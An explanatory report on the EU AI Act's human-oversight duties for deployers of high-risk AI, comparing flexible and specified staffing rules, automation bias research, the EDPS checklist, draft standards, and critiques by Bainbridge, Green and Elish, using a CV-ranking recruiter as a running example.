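# Staffing human oversight of high-risk AI: duties on deployers for training, workload, attention and fatigue

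## What the law asks of organisations that use high-risk AI

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch an automated system, notice its errors and act on them. Lawmakers increasingly require it of organisations that use AI for decisions with serious consequences, such as hiring and lending. Appointing an overseer achieves little if that person has too many cases, too little training or no real power to refuse what the system proposes. Specialists in aviation and other safety-critical trades have worked on versions of this problem for decades. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit form of the duty.

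A recruiter at a logistics company has 200 applications for one post. Software ranks the applicants from their CVs, and the recruiter works down the list and decides whom to invite to interview. Under the AI Act, the firm that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the *provider*. The logistics company, which uses the software under its own authority, is the *deployer*. The recruiter is the *overseer*, the person the deployer has assigned to monitor the system and intervene when needed. Moving an applicant from place 140 to the interview list, or setting the whole ranking aside, is an *override*.

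The ranking software is also a *high-risk* system, meaning it is subject to the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example, along with exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

### The deployer's duties under Article 26

Article 26 sets out most of the logistics company's duties. Its second paragraph, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

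The Act defines none of those four terms. For the recruiter, competence presumably means being able to judge an application without the ranking, and training means learning how this particular tool works and where it is weak. Authority would mean that the recruiter can move an applicant up the list without having to persuade a manager. Support is the broadest term and could include a minimum time per application, a colleague to consult or cover during breaks. Anyone arguing that the Act already covers working conditions will probably start with this term. The word "necessary" strengthens that argument, since a person checking five hundred rankings a day needs more support than someone checking ten.

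Article 26(3), however, preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. An authority enforcing the Act could argue that a recruiter with a few seconds for each applicant lacks the necessary support. The company could reply that Article 26(3) leaves it to decide how many applicants each recruiter handles. But the freedom exists so that the deployer can implement the provider's oversight measures, so it would hardly cover a roster that defeats them. No court has decided the point, because the duty does not apply yet.

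The provider's instructions could in principle fill the gap, because Article 26(1) obliges deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to those instructions. A provider could include a limit on how many rankings one person should review an hour. The wording leaves it unclear whether this limit would bind the logistics company, given its freedom under Article 26(3). Providers also have a commercial reason not to set one, since it would make their product more expensive to run.

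Article 26(5) adds duties that last as long as the system is in use. The deployer must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the enforcing authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act deems banks and other financial institutions to meet the monitoring duty if they comply with the governance rules in financial services law.

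In practice, the duty to suspend depends heavily on the overseer. Suppose the software systematically ranks applicants with employment gaps lower. The company learns of it only if the recruiter notices the pattern across many rankings and has somebody to report it to. Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, where they control them, for at least six months. These logs can help reconstruct such a pattern afterwards, but only if somebody suspects it and checks them.

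Article 26 does not specify a maximum caseload, a shift length, a rest period, a minimum number of overseers or a number of training hours. Working-time law still applies, because Article 26(3) leaves a deployer's other obligations under EU and national law intact, but legislators did not write that law with AI monitoring in mind.

### The provider's side: Article 14

Article 14 deals with the same overseer through requirements for the design of the system that the provider supplies. Under the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures must match its risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the product or identify it as one for the deployer to carry out.

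The provider must then deliver the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate", do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
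- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

For the CV software, this might mean a note on which kinds of career the ranking handles badly, a display of the factors behind each score, and a control that lets the recruiter reorder the list. These are all part of the product or its documentation. The provider can also supply a stop button, but only the deployer can decide not to penalise employees for the delay when they use it.

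The item on over-reliance obliges the provider only to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency. It does not require anyone to show that overseers rely on the system less, and a person can know that people trust machines too much and still do so.

The Act specifies a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two may come from different organisations and that one of them may be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control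 or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in these fields can do a great deal of harm.

Article 14(5) shows that the EU's legislators were willing to set a staffing figure when they thought the stakes justified it. That figure covers how many people must check a match, but not how long they must look, how many matches each may handle in a shift, or whether the second person may know what the first decided.

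### What changed in July 2026

None of these oversight duties is in force yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. For stand-alone systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment software, the duties begin on 2 December 2027. For AI that falls under EU product-safety law through Annex I, such as AI in medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley counts these as delays of sixteen and twelve months. Legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

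For many overseers, the Act's protection will start even later. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies to a type and model, so it also covers a further copy of an old model bought in 2029. If the logistics company's software went on sale in 2026 and its design stays the same, the recruiter may work for years without the protection of Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

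The Omnibus did not change the oversight provisions, and Article 26(2) and 26(3) keep their original wording in the copy of the consolidated law in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. However, AI in machinery has moved to a part of Annex I to which most of the Act, including Article 26, does not apply. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, but the list of provisions it has to reproduce includes Article 14 and not Article 26. A factory that uses AI as a safety component in a machine may therefore get a product built for oversight without any duty under the Act to staff that oversight. The amended Article 96 also includes Article 26 among the subjects on which the Commission is to issue guidelines, which could give examples of adequate staffing without a new law.

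The amendment did loosen a related duty in Article 4, which concerns *AI literacy*, roughly the knowledge and skills that people need to use AI in an informed way. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, high-risk or not. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development" of it, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies and feedback that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation.

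Article 4 now prescribes little. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its guidance *AI literacy* that an organisation needs no standardised training, certificate or AI officer and may choose the training content itself. The regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results.

Article 26(2) still requires a result, at least on paper: the people whom the deployer assigns must have the necessary competence and training. The softer Article 4, which now requires only an effort, does not change this. A company that sends its recruiters on a general course about AI has probably satisfied Article 4, but the course alone does not show that any of them can spot a bad ranking.

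### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. The Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes the new law as narrower than the first.

The EU duty applies for as long as a system is in use, whereas Colorado's begins when a person asks for "meaningful human review" of an adverse outcome, such as a rejected job application, in a decision that an automated system materially influenced. The deployer must offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, training for the review, and enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. Colorado also sets two conditions that go beyond Articles 14 and 26. The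 reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, which for a recruiter would mean reading the application itself, and must not "default to the system output". This last condition regulates the reviewer's conduct, while the EU text covers only awareness of the tendency to default to the output.

Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. Under the rules, a system's score or ranking of a person is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. Staney advises that an employer who wants to rebut this presumption will need evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had, and whether the recruiter could disagree. On Staney's reading, time per case would therefore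 matter as evidence, although the statute sets no minimum.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, the rough counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, to provide for human management and supervision of the system. The Act itself does not specify figures for caseload or hours either.

### How overseers fail, and how to score them

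None of these laws sets working conditions for the people who oversee high-risk AI, so any argument for setting them has to rest on evidence about how people perform. That evidence comes mostly from psychology and the study of work, which have their own vocabulary.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The recruiter may follow a bad ranking despite contrary evidence in the CV, or may overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. *Vigilance decrement* is the tendency to miss more rare events the longer a monitoring task lasts. It matters less for someone reading applications than for someone watching a screen where almost nothing happens.

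*Workload* is the demand a task places on a person's time and attention. It becomes *overload*, which some writers call overstimulation, when there are more cases, alerts or signals than the person can process well in the time available. *Fatigue* is reduced capacity to perform. Its causes include lost sleep, time of day, long hours and sustained effort.

Overload, fatigue, inattention and automation bias often occur together, but they call for different rules. A longer rest period will not help a well-rested recruiter who has 600 applications to clear before lunch. A night-shift operator watching a single quiet system may still miss the one alarm that matters, and a cap on caseload would not prevent that. Automation bias can affect even a rested person with plenty of time.

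Researchers usually score an overseer by sorting decisions according to whether the system was right. A *hit* is an error that the overseer catches. A *miss* is an error that the overseer lets through, and a *false alarm* is an override of an output that was correct. Suppose the software misjudges 10 of the 200 applicants and gets the other 190 right, and compare two recruiters who check the same list:

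| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 12 | 40 |
| Hits (of 10 errors) | 7 | 9 |
| Misses | 3 | 1 |
| False alarms (of 190 correct outputs) | 5 | 31 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.6% | 16.3% |

Recruiter B catches more errors than Recruiter A, but partly because B overrides more outputs overall. A recruiter who reversed every output would have a perfect hit rate but would also reverse every correct output. Psychologists therefore distinguish a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from their general readiness to intervene. The standard measure of this ability, *d′* ("d-prime"), is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. *d′* is about 2.5 for Recruiter A and 2.3 for Recruiter B, so A is slightly the better judge despite missing more errors. Which recruiter an employer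 should prefer depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss means that a qualified person loses a job, and a false alarm means one unnecessary interview, B may well be the better choice.

These figures are hard to obtain outside an experiment. A company can detect some false alarms in hiring, because it sees when an applicant the recruiter put forward performs poorly. It usually can't detect a miss, because it never sees how the person it wrongly turned away would have performed. Researchers therefore mostly use cases whose right answer they already know.

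## Two views on how specific the duty should be

Lawmakers who want overseers to catch errors can require adequate oversight and let each deployer decide how to provide it, as Article 26 of the AI Act roughly does. They can also write working conditions into the law, such as a maximum number of cases per shift. Few writers on the question hold either view without qualification, and several of the best arguments for both come from a single legal paper.

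### The case for a flexible duty

A bank employee who checks an AI system's loan recommendations reads a steady flow of files. Someone who monitors driverless vehicles from a control room may have nothing to do for an hour and then a few seconds to react. A limit on cases per shift could protect the bank employee but has little meaning in the control room. A limit on unbroken screen time might help the person monitoring vehicles, but it could merely interrupt the bank employee halfway through a file.

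The time an overseer needs varies even within one job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in its 2025 briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. A system has labelled a photograph as showing a person driving. An overseer can confirm the label quickly, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is committing an offence. The EDPS concludes that there is "no one-size-fits-all model for human oversight", although much of the briefing better supports the other side of the debate.

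Article 26(3) leaves deployers freedom for similar reasons. A deployer knows how experienced its staff are, how hard its cases are and when its deadlines fall, while the provider can only guess. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), applies the same idea in a non-binding guide, in which the provider supplies guidance on governing the system and the deployer adapts it to its own structure and procedures.

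A fixed number can also be wrong. Suppose a law capped loan checks at 60 per eight-hour shift, which allows eight minutes for each. A bank whose files take three minutes to check properly would need more than two and a half times as many checkers as the work requires. At a lender whose files take twenty minutes, the cap would allow a pace too fast for anyone to check them properly, and managers could cite the law to defend it.

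Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn against prescribing specific measures in advance for all uses of AI, because such measures are likely to miss what matters in a particular context. They would decide for each system which causes of automation bias are most relevant. Their warning concerns measures that make overseers aware of the bias, not caseload limits. But if the causes differ between a bank and a control room, the right limits presumably differ too.

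Measures against over-reliance may also lead overseers to discount correct outputs, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out. They note that psychologists have documented an opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Nobody yet understands well how the two tendencies interact. A rule that made every recruiter act like Recruiter B, who caught nine bad rankings and reversed 31 sound ones, would cost the deployer money and harm some of the people the system had judged correctly.

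Detailed rules tend to burden small deployers most. A lender with one credit officer can't rotate staff or assign a second reviewer. In July 2026, EU lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as a reason for loosening the duty on AI literacy. But open-ended duties can also be expensive, which weakens the argument from cost. A small lender may have to pay a lawyer to explain what "necessary support" means, while it could understand a numerical limit without help. Some small firms would probably prefer a slightly wrong figure to an open-ended duty.

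Numerical limits can also become outdated. One person might be able to check more cases if a system becomes more accurate, but fewer if its rare errors become harder to spot. In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Lawmakers did amend it a year later, but they postponed the oversight duties without changing their wording. If legislators had put a caseload limit in Article 26 in 2024, it might well have stayed the same even if the software had changed.

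A further objection is that a list of conditions could be extended indefinitely. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives maximum durations for oversight tasks as one of an unlimited number of possible requirements, each of which could be specified in more or less detail. Checklists are a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, but they may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk, because a deployer could respect every limit and still employ overseers who approve whatever the system proposes.

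Supporters of a flexible duty can argue that it is still a strict one. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a company that never checks whether its awareness measures work has not met the legal standard. On this reading, the deployer may choose its own methods but has to achieve the result. The approach works only if somebody can measure the result, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be difficult.

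### The case for specified working conditions

Laux and Ruschemeier also make the main legal argument for the other side. Psychologists have linked automation bias to factors including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability for outcomes, the social environment and the way a system presents information. The provider controls the system's design, interface and instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and working environment. The deployer can also train its staff, test candidates for susceptibility to bias before appointing them, and build more diverse teams. Yet the Act names automation bias only in Article 14, among the provider's duties, and not in Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties.

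According to the paper, this stems from the EU's tradition of product-safety law, which concentrates on whoever supplies the product. Negotiators discussed moving a significant part of oversight to users and deployers, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect this.

The recruiter could face this mismatch if the provider of the CV software displays a warning about over-reliance at the top of every ranking. With 600 applications to clear before lunch, the recruiter reads the warning once at most. The provider has arguably done what Article 14 requires of it, and it has no control over the recruiter's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 requires measures that actually make the bias less likely, but they see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty only to notify users.

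They propose an interpretation, which they call plausible, to close part of the gap. A court could read "necessary" in Article 26(2) in light of Article 14, so that deployers would have to enable awareness of automation bias to the extent that they control its causes. This would still be only a duty about awareness, and a lighter workload reduces the bias without making anyone more aware of it. They therefore criticise the Act for limiting itself unnecessarily to awareness.

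Someone who favours specified conditions can go further than the two authors do. If deployers control workload, and workload contributes to the failure the Act is meant to prevent, then the deployer's duties should mention workload. Otherwise the decision rests with the party that has the most reason to economise. Organisations usually buy these systems to decide faster, and every minute of human review reduces the saving, while the harm from a missed error falls mainly on the rejected applicant or borrower.

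The EDPS's 2025 briefing describes cases in which this seems to have happened. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, staff formally had to review debt notices before they went out, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

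Neither case isolates the effect of workload, because several things went wrong at once. Both involved public bodies, so private companies are evidently not alone in facing pressure to economise. The EDPS picked these examples to illustrate failure, so they cannot show how often deployers choose badly when they are free to choose.

The briefing as a whole challenges assumptions that the EDPS considers too optimistic, including that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that overseers really have the authority to decide, and that they know what to do and are in a fit state to do it. The EDPS warns that if lawmakers build rules on such assumptions, the obligations may be "unclear or insufficiently detailed". That comes close to describing Article 26(2), although the briefing does not name the provision and disclaims any legal interpretation.

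Beyond awareness, the EDPS briefing recommends that organisations offer stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours, allow enough time for review, and make sure that nobody has to fear consequences for overriding the system. It says training should include examples of the system getting things wrong. For critical decisions it suggests a second reviewer, who either checks the first person's decision or judges the case without knowing it. To maintain attention it proposes "awareness checkpoints", short questions or simulated anomalies that make overseers engage with the system again. The briefing gives no figures for any of these measures, so it provides stronger support for the claim that working conditions matter than for any particular limit on them.

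Specified conditions are also easier to enforce, because a labour inspector can check a roster against a limit in an afternoon but cannot inspect an overseer's awareness. They help overseers object to excessive work as well. A recruiter whose manager hands over another 200 applications at four o'clock can point to a limit of 80 a day much more easily than to a general right to "support".

Flexible guidance can even increase the workload. AESIA usually recommends that in high-risk uses a person validate each of the system's actions, even when there are many, but it gives no figure for how many one person can validate. A deployer that followed this advice without hiring anyone would comply with the guide while overloading its staff.

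### A checklist for EU institutions

In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) turned its briefing into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, the closest thing in EU policy to a list of working conditions for overseers. The checklist is a non-binding self-assessment tool for EU institutions, so the recruiter's employer is free to ignore it. The EDPS states that it did not design the checklist for formal compliance assessments, and that the checklist does not determine where the law requires human oversight.

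Seven of its items bear directly on how overseers work.

*Maximum workload.* Under the checklist, operators (its word for overseers) have a maximum quota for each shift. The EDPS does not suggest a number, so each institution has to choose its own. A quota also does not guarantee time for any single case, since half a day's work can arrive in the last hour. But the item is under a heading about realistic timeframes, so an institution that took the heading seriously would also have to consider minutes per case.

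A rule against parallel tasks would bar people from doing other work while they oversee a system. A recruiter, for example, would not answer the phone between applications. The rule would not require a full-time overseer, and a small employer could probably comply by setting aside two undisturbed hours a day.

One checklist item is a formal rule giving operators cool-down periods, which are breaks from high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, to sustain the quality of their judgement and protect their well-being. The checklist does not specify how long or frequent the breaks should be. People who review violent images clearly qualify. Whether the recruiter does depends on what counts as high-stakes, and an unemployed applicant and the employer might disagree about that.

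*Task rotation* moves operators between tasks so that they do not become habituated to one. This may conflict with another item on the list, which calls for people with expertise in the relevant field. A credit specialist who spends every other week on unrelated work has less chance to become habituated but also gets less practice judging credit.

*Decisions without the system.* The institution periodically tests how operators decide without automated support. The wording is about testing, though the tests also give operators some practice. The results could serve as a baseline. If a recruiter's choices change greatly once the ranking appears, the employer knows that the ranking strongly influences them.

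*Inserted anomalies.* The institution regularly places artificial errors in the workflow and records how accurately and how fast operators respond. Airport security staff already face similar tests, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans. The EDPS allows inserted errors only where the test will not impair the operator's performance or affect any individual. AESIA recommends a similar "forced error" function but would confine it to test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one.

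The examples each side has in mind probably explain some of this difference. A fictitious applicant in the recruiter's list does no harm if somebody removes it before the invitations go out. One example in the Spanish guide is a wrong insulin dose that a doctor has to catch, and few hospitals would want to try that on a real patient. A test environment avoids this risk, but people who know they are being tested may pay more attention than usual.

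The checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, a formal mechanism that lets operators pause or stop the entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. Article 14 provides for a stop button, and the checklist adds protection for the person who presses it.

In the checklist, task rotation and the tests without automated support apply to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people. The other five conditions apply only where operators supervise the system and have the authority to intervene. To help show whether the conditions are working, the checklist also calls for institutions to set indicators such as the share of errors detected and the frequency of overrides, report them to management, and audit a sample of past decisions. The only percentage in the document is a 10% sampling rate, which the EDPS gives as an example.

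The debate tends to overlook the option of a statute that obliges every deployer to set a workload limit, record the reasons for it and keep to it, without specifying the limit itself. This would answer the objection that a bank and a control room need different numbers. It would also be easy to evade, because the logistics company could set a limit of 600 applications a day and still comply, unless it had to justify the figure with data on errors or an authority could reject it. A duty to collect such data would make the rule much stronger.

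### Technical standards as a middle course

In EU product law, a statute sets a general objective and European standards bodies write a detailed technical standard that describes how to meet it. If the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it "benefit from a presumption of conformity" with the law, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry for a related standard. A provider may depart from the standard but must then show by other means that its product complies. Standards bodies can revise a standard without an amendment to the Act.

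The draft standard for human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, oversight still belonged to Part 1 of the series. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, expected that part to provide structured methods for turning the legal duties into engineering and governance measures. Oversight has since become a separate Part 3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August and invited public comments until 7 October, according to its entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

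The table of contents that DIN has published covers much of what the two views dispute. It lists a clause called "Overload and conflict", one on the time available for a reaction, and one on reviewing who has been assigned to oversight. A longer part covers measures that the provider specifies and the deployer carries out, including limits on remaining risk. Another part has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. Testing would go beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness.

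The title "Overload and conflict" does not show how strict the clause is. The clause could limit the number of alerts one person receives, or merely instruct people to think about the problem. It is in a part on risk management, which suggests that the provider treats overload as one risk to identify among others.

Even a strict clause might not change the recruiter's working day. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the draft, describes the standard as intended primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which are mostly providers. The presumption of conformity likewise concerns products rather than staff rosters. The standard could still affect deployers indirectly if a provider that followed it wrote a workload limit into the instructions for use, though it is unclear whether such a limit would bind the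 deployer.

European technical standards have dealt with workload before. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises EN 614-2, a standard on designing work tasks around machines, under which designers should avoid both overload and underload for operators, including in abnormal and worst-case conditions. A maximum caseload would not address underload, which affects the vehicle monitor who has nothing to do for an hour.

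The main objection to the middle course is that industry has too much influence over the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that industry dominates the committees and that independent experts and civil society have little or no say. The group sees standard-setting as a political activity that companies present as a technical one. For example, companies that sell AI would help write caseload limits, even though those limits would raise the cost of using AI.

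The procedure offers some protection. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes to involve more groups in standardisation, notes that ongoing projects are confidential but that every European standard goes through a public enquiry before adoption. To take part, people must know about the enquiry and have time to study a technical text, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy. The BSI page recorded four comments on the oversight draft. People may have sent others by different routes, but four comments do not suggest wide participation.

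Laux and Ruschemeier share the worry about industry influence but still prefer standards to amending the Act, because the standards are not yet finished. They propose a *state-of-research clause*, which would oblige providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with current research on how people work with AI and to act on it. Such a clause would not become outdated as a fixed number would, but it would require a small lender to follow psychological research that they describe as uncertain. Perhaps for this reason, they also mention a simpler alternative, a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They consider experimental testing of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find it too costly to require everywhere.

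ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, covers deployers more directly. It was open for public comment until 16 February 2026. Its stated scope is human control and monitoring of AI systems in all types of organisation, so it would cover the logistics company as well as its supplier. It would recommend practices rather than require them, and following it would not give anyone a presumption of conformity under the AI Act unless the EU adopted and cited it.

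The European Commission could also add detail through guidelines. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among those the Commission planned to develop in 2026. These could say, for instance, that a deployer should be able to explain how it set its caseloads. They would not bind the courts, but a company that ignored them would have to explain why.

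### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the dispute is about who should pay for a badly written rule. If a caseload limit is too strict, the deployer bears the cost. If a general duty is too loose, the cost falls on the applicant whose file nobody had time to read. Evidence cannot settle which of these is worse. But people on the two sides also make different assumptions about how overseers and deployers behave, and research can test those:

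- Does training help overseers catch more of a system's errors, or does it mainly teach them that they might miss some? The law could reasonably name a type of training only if that type reliably works.
- How quickly does attention fall during monitoring, and do rotation, breaks and inserted test errors restore it? Most of the experience with such measures comes from trades like airport security, and it may not carry over to a recruiter or a loan officer.
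- Is there a caseload beyond which people miss many more errors, and does it lie at a similar level in different settings? If it varies widely, a single legal maximum would be arbitrary, and the most the law could sensibly do is make each deployer find its own.
- Do limits on hours and compulsory rest reduce errors, or do deployers make up the lost time by speeding up the rest of the shift?
- Do overseers with formal authority to override or stop a system use it when their managers want speed? If they do not, a rule that grants authority needs protection against reprisals alongside it.
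- Can an authority tell from outside whether a particular deployer's oversight works? If it can, a flexible duty is enforceable and the case for detailed conditions becomes much weaker. If it cannot, limits on caseload and hours may be worth having even when they are somewhat inaccurate, because an inspector can at least check them.

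## The view that duties on overseers are the wrong safeguard

Supporters of flexible duties and of fixed limits both assume that an overseer with enough time, training and authority will catch a useful share of a system's errors. Some researchers doubt this. Others worry that a law focused on the overseer places too little responsibility on the people who chose the system. If they are right, a caseload limit for the recruiter may be only a small improvement to a bad arrangement.

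### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The oldest version of the argument comes from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines processes that a computer runs while a human operator stands by for emergencies. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as they know how to and leave the remaining tasks to people. The operator then has to watch the computer and take over when it fails.

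It is odd to ask an operator to monitor a computer that the company installed to do the job better than the operator. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has little basis for that judgement either. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

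For example, suppose the ranking software judges 190 of 200 applicants correctly, the recruiter working alone would judge 160 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The recruiter would disagree with the software about 46 applicants and be right about only 8 of them. If the recruiter reversed the software's judgment every time they disagreed, there would be 40 errors instead of 10.

But a recruiter doesn't have to act on every disagreement. Recruiter A in the earlier example caught seven errors and introduced five, which left eight errors instead of ten. Someone who is a worse judge than the software on average can still improve the result by recognising which disagreements matter. For instance, the recruiter might know that a CV gap the software treated as unemployment was parental leave. Bainbridge's argument is therefore strongest where a programmer can specify the decision completely,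 and weaker where the overseer has information the system lacks.

Operators who only watch also get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same concern to AI, which now does the work that used to keep overseers competent.

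Bainbridge still sees a use for operators, and suggests they take manual control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. But some failures develop within seconds, too fast for a person to respond. If engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

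### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably.

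An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. Giving the employee real discretion may not help much either, because people often override correct outputs or accept incorrect ones. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode risk assessment tools, detaining defendants whom the tools had recommended for release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

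Policies that call for meaningful human involvement usually expect overseers to understand the system, weigh other evidence and have the authority to disagree. Judges already have that authority. In some experiments, explanations meant to help people understand the system made them trust its output more, even when it was wrong.

Some of the evidence is favourable to oversight. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Much of the other evidence comes from risk scores and facial recognition tools in use before 2022, and some comes from experiments with lay people. It gives good reason to doubt oversight as agencies practised it then, but it does not show that oversight would still fail under better working conditions.

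Green then argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. Worried about errors and bias, the court required a list of warnings and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since the score is useless if it cannot change any sentence and needs its own justification if it can.

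Green argues that oversight policies also let officials and suppliers credit the algorithm for successes and blame employees for failures. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve its use. Green's proposal covers the decision whether to use a system at all, while Article 26 of the AI Act starts once a deployer is already using it.

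### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator shields the technology from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into switching off the backup pumps. Managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspapers still attributed the accident mainly to "human error", by which they meant mistakes by the operators.

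The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows how safety rules can help shift blame onto human operators. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. But under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots had failed. The AI Act could have a similar effect, because once a provider has met Article 14 by supplying a system that people can oversee, an error that nobody catches looks like the recruiter's fault.

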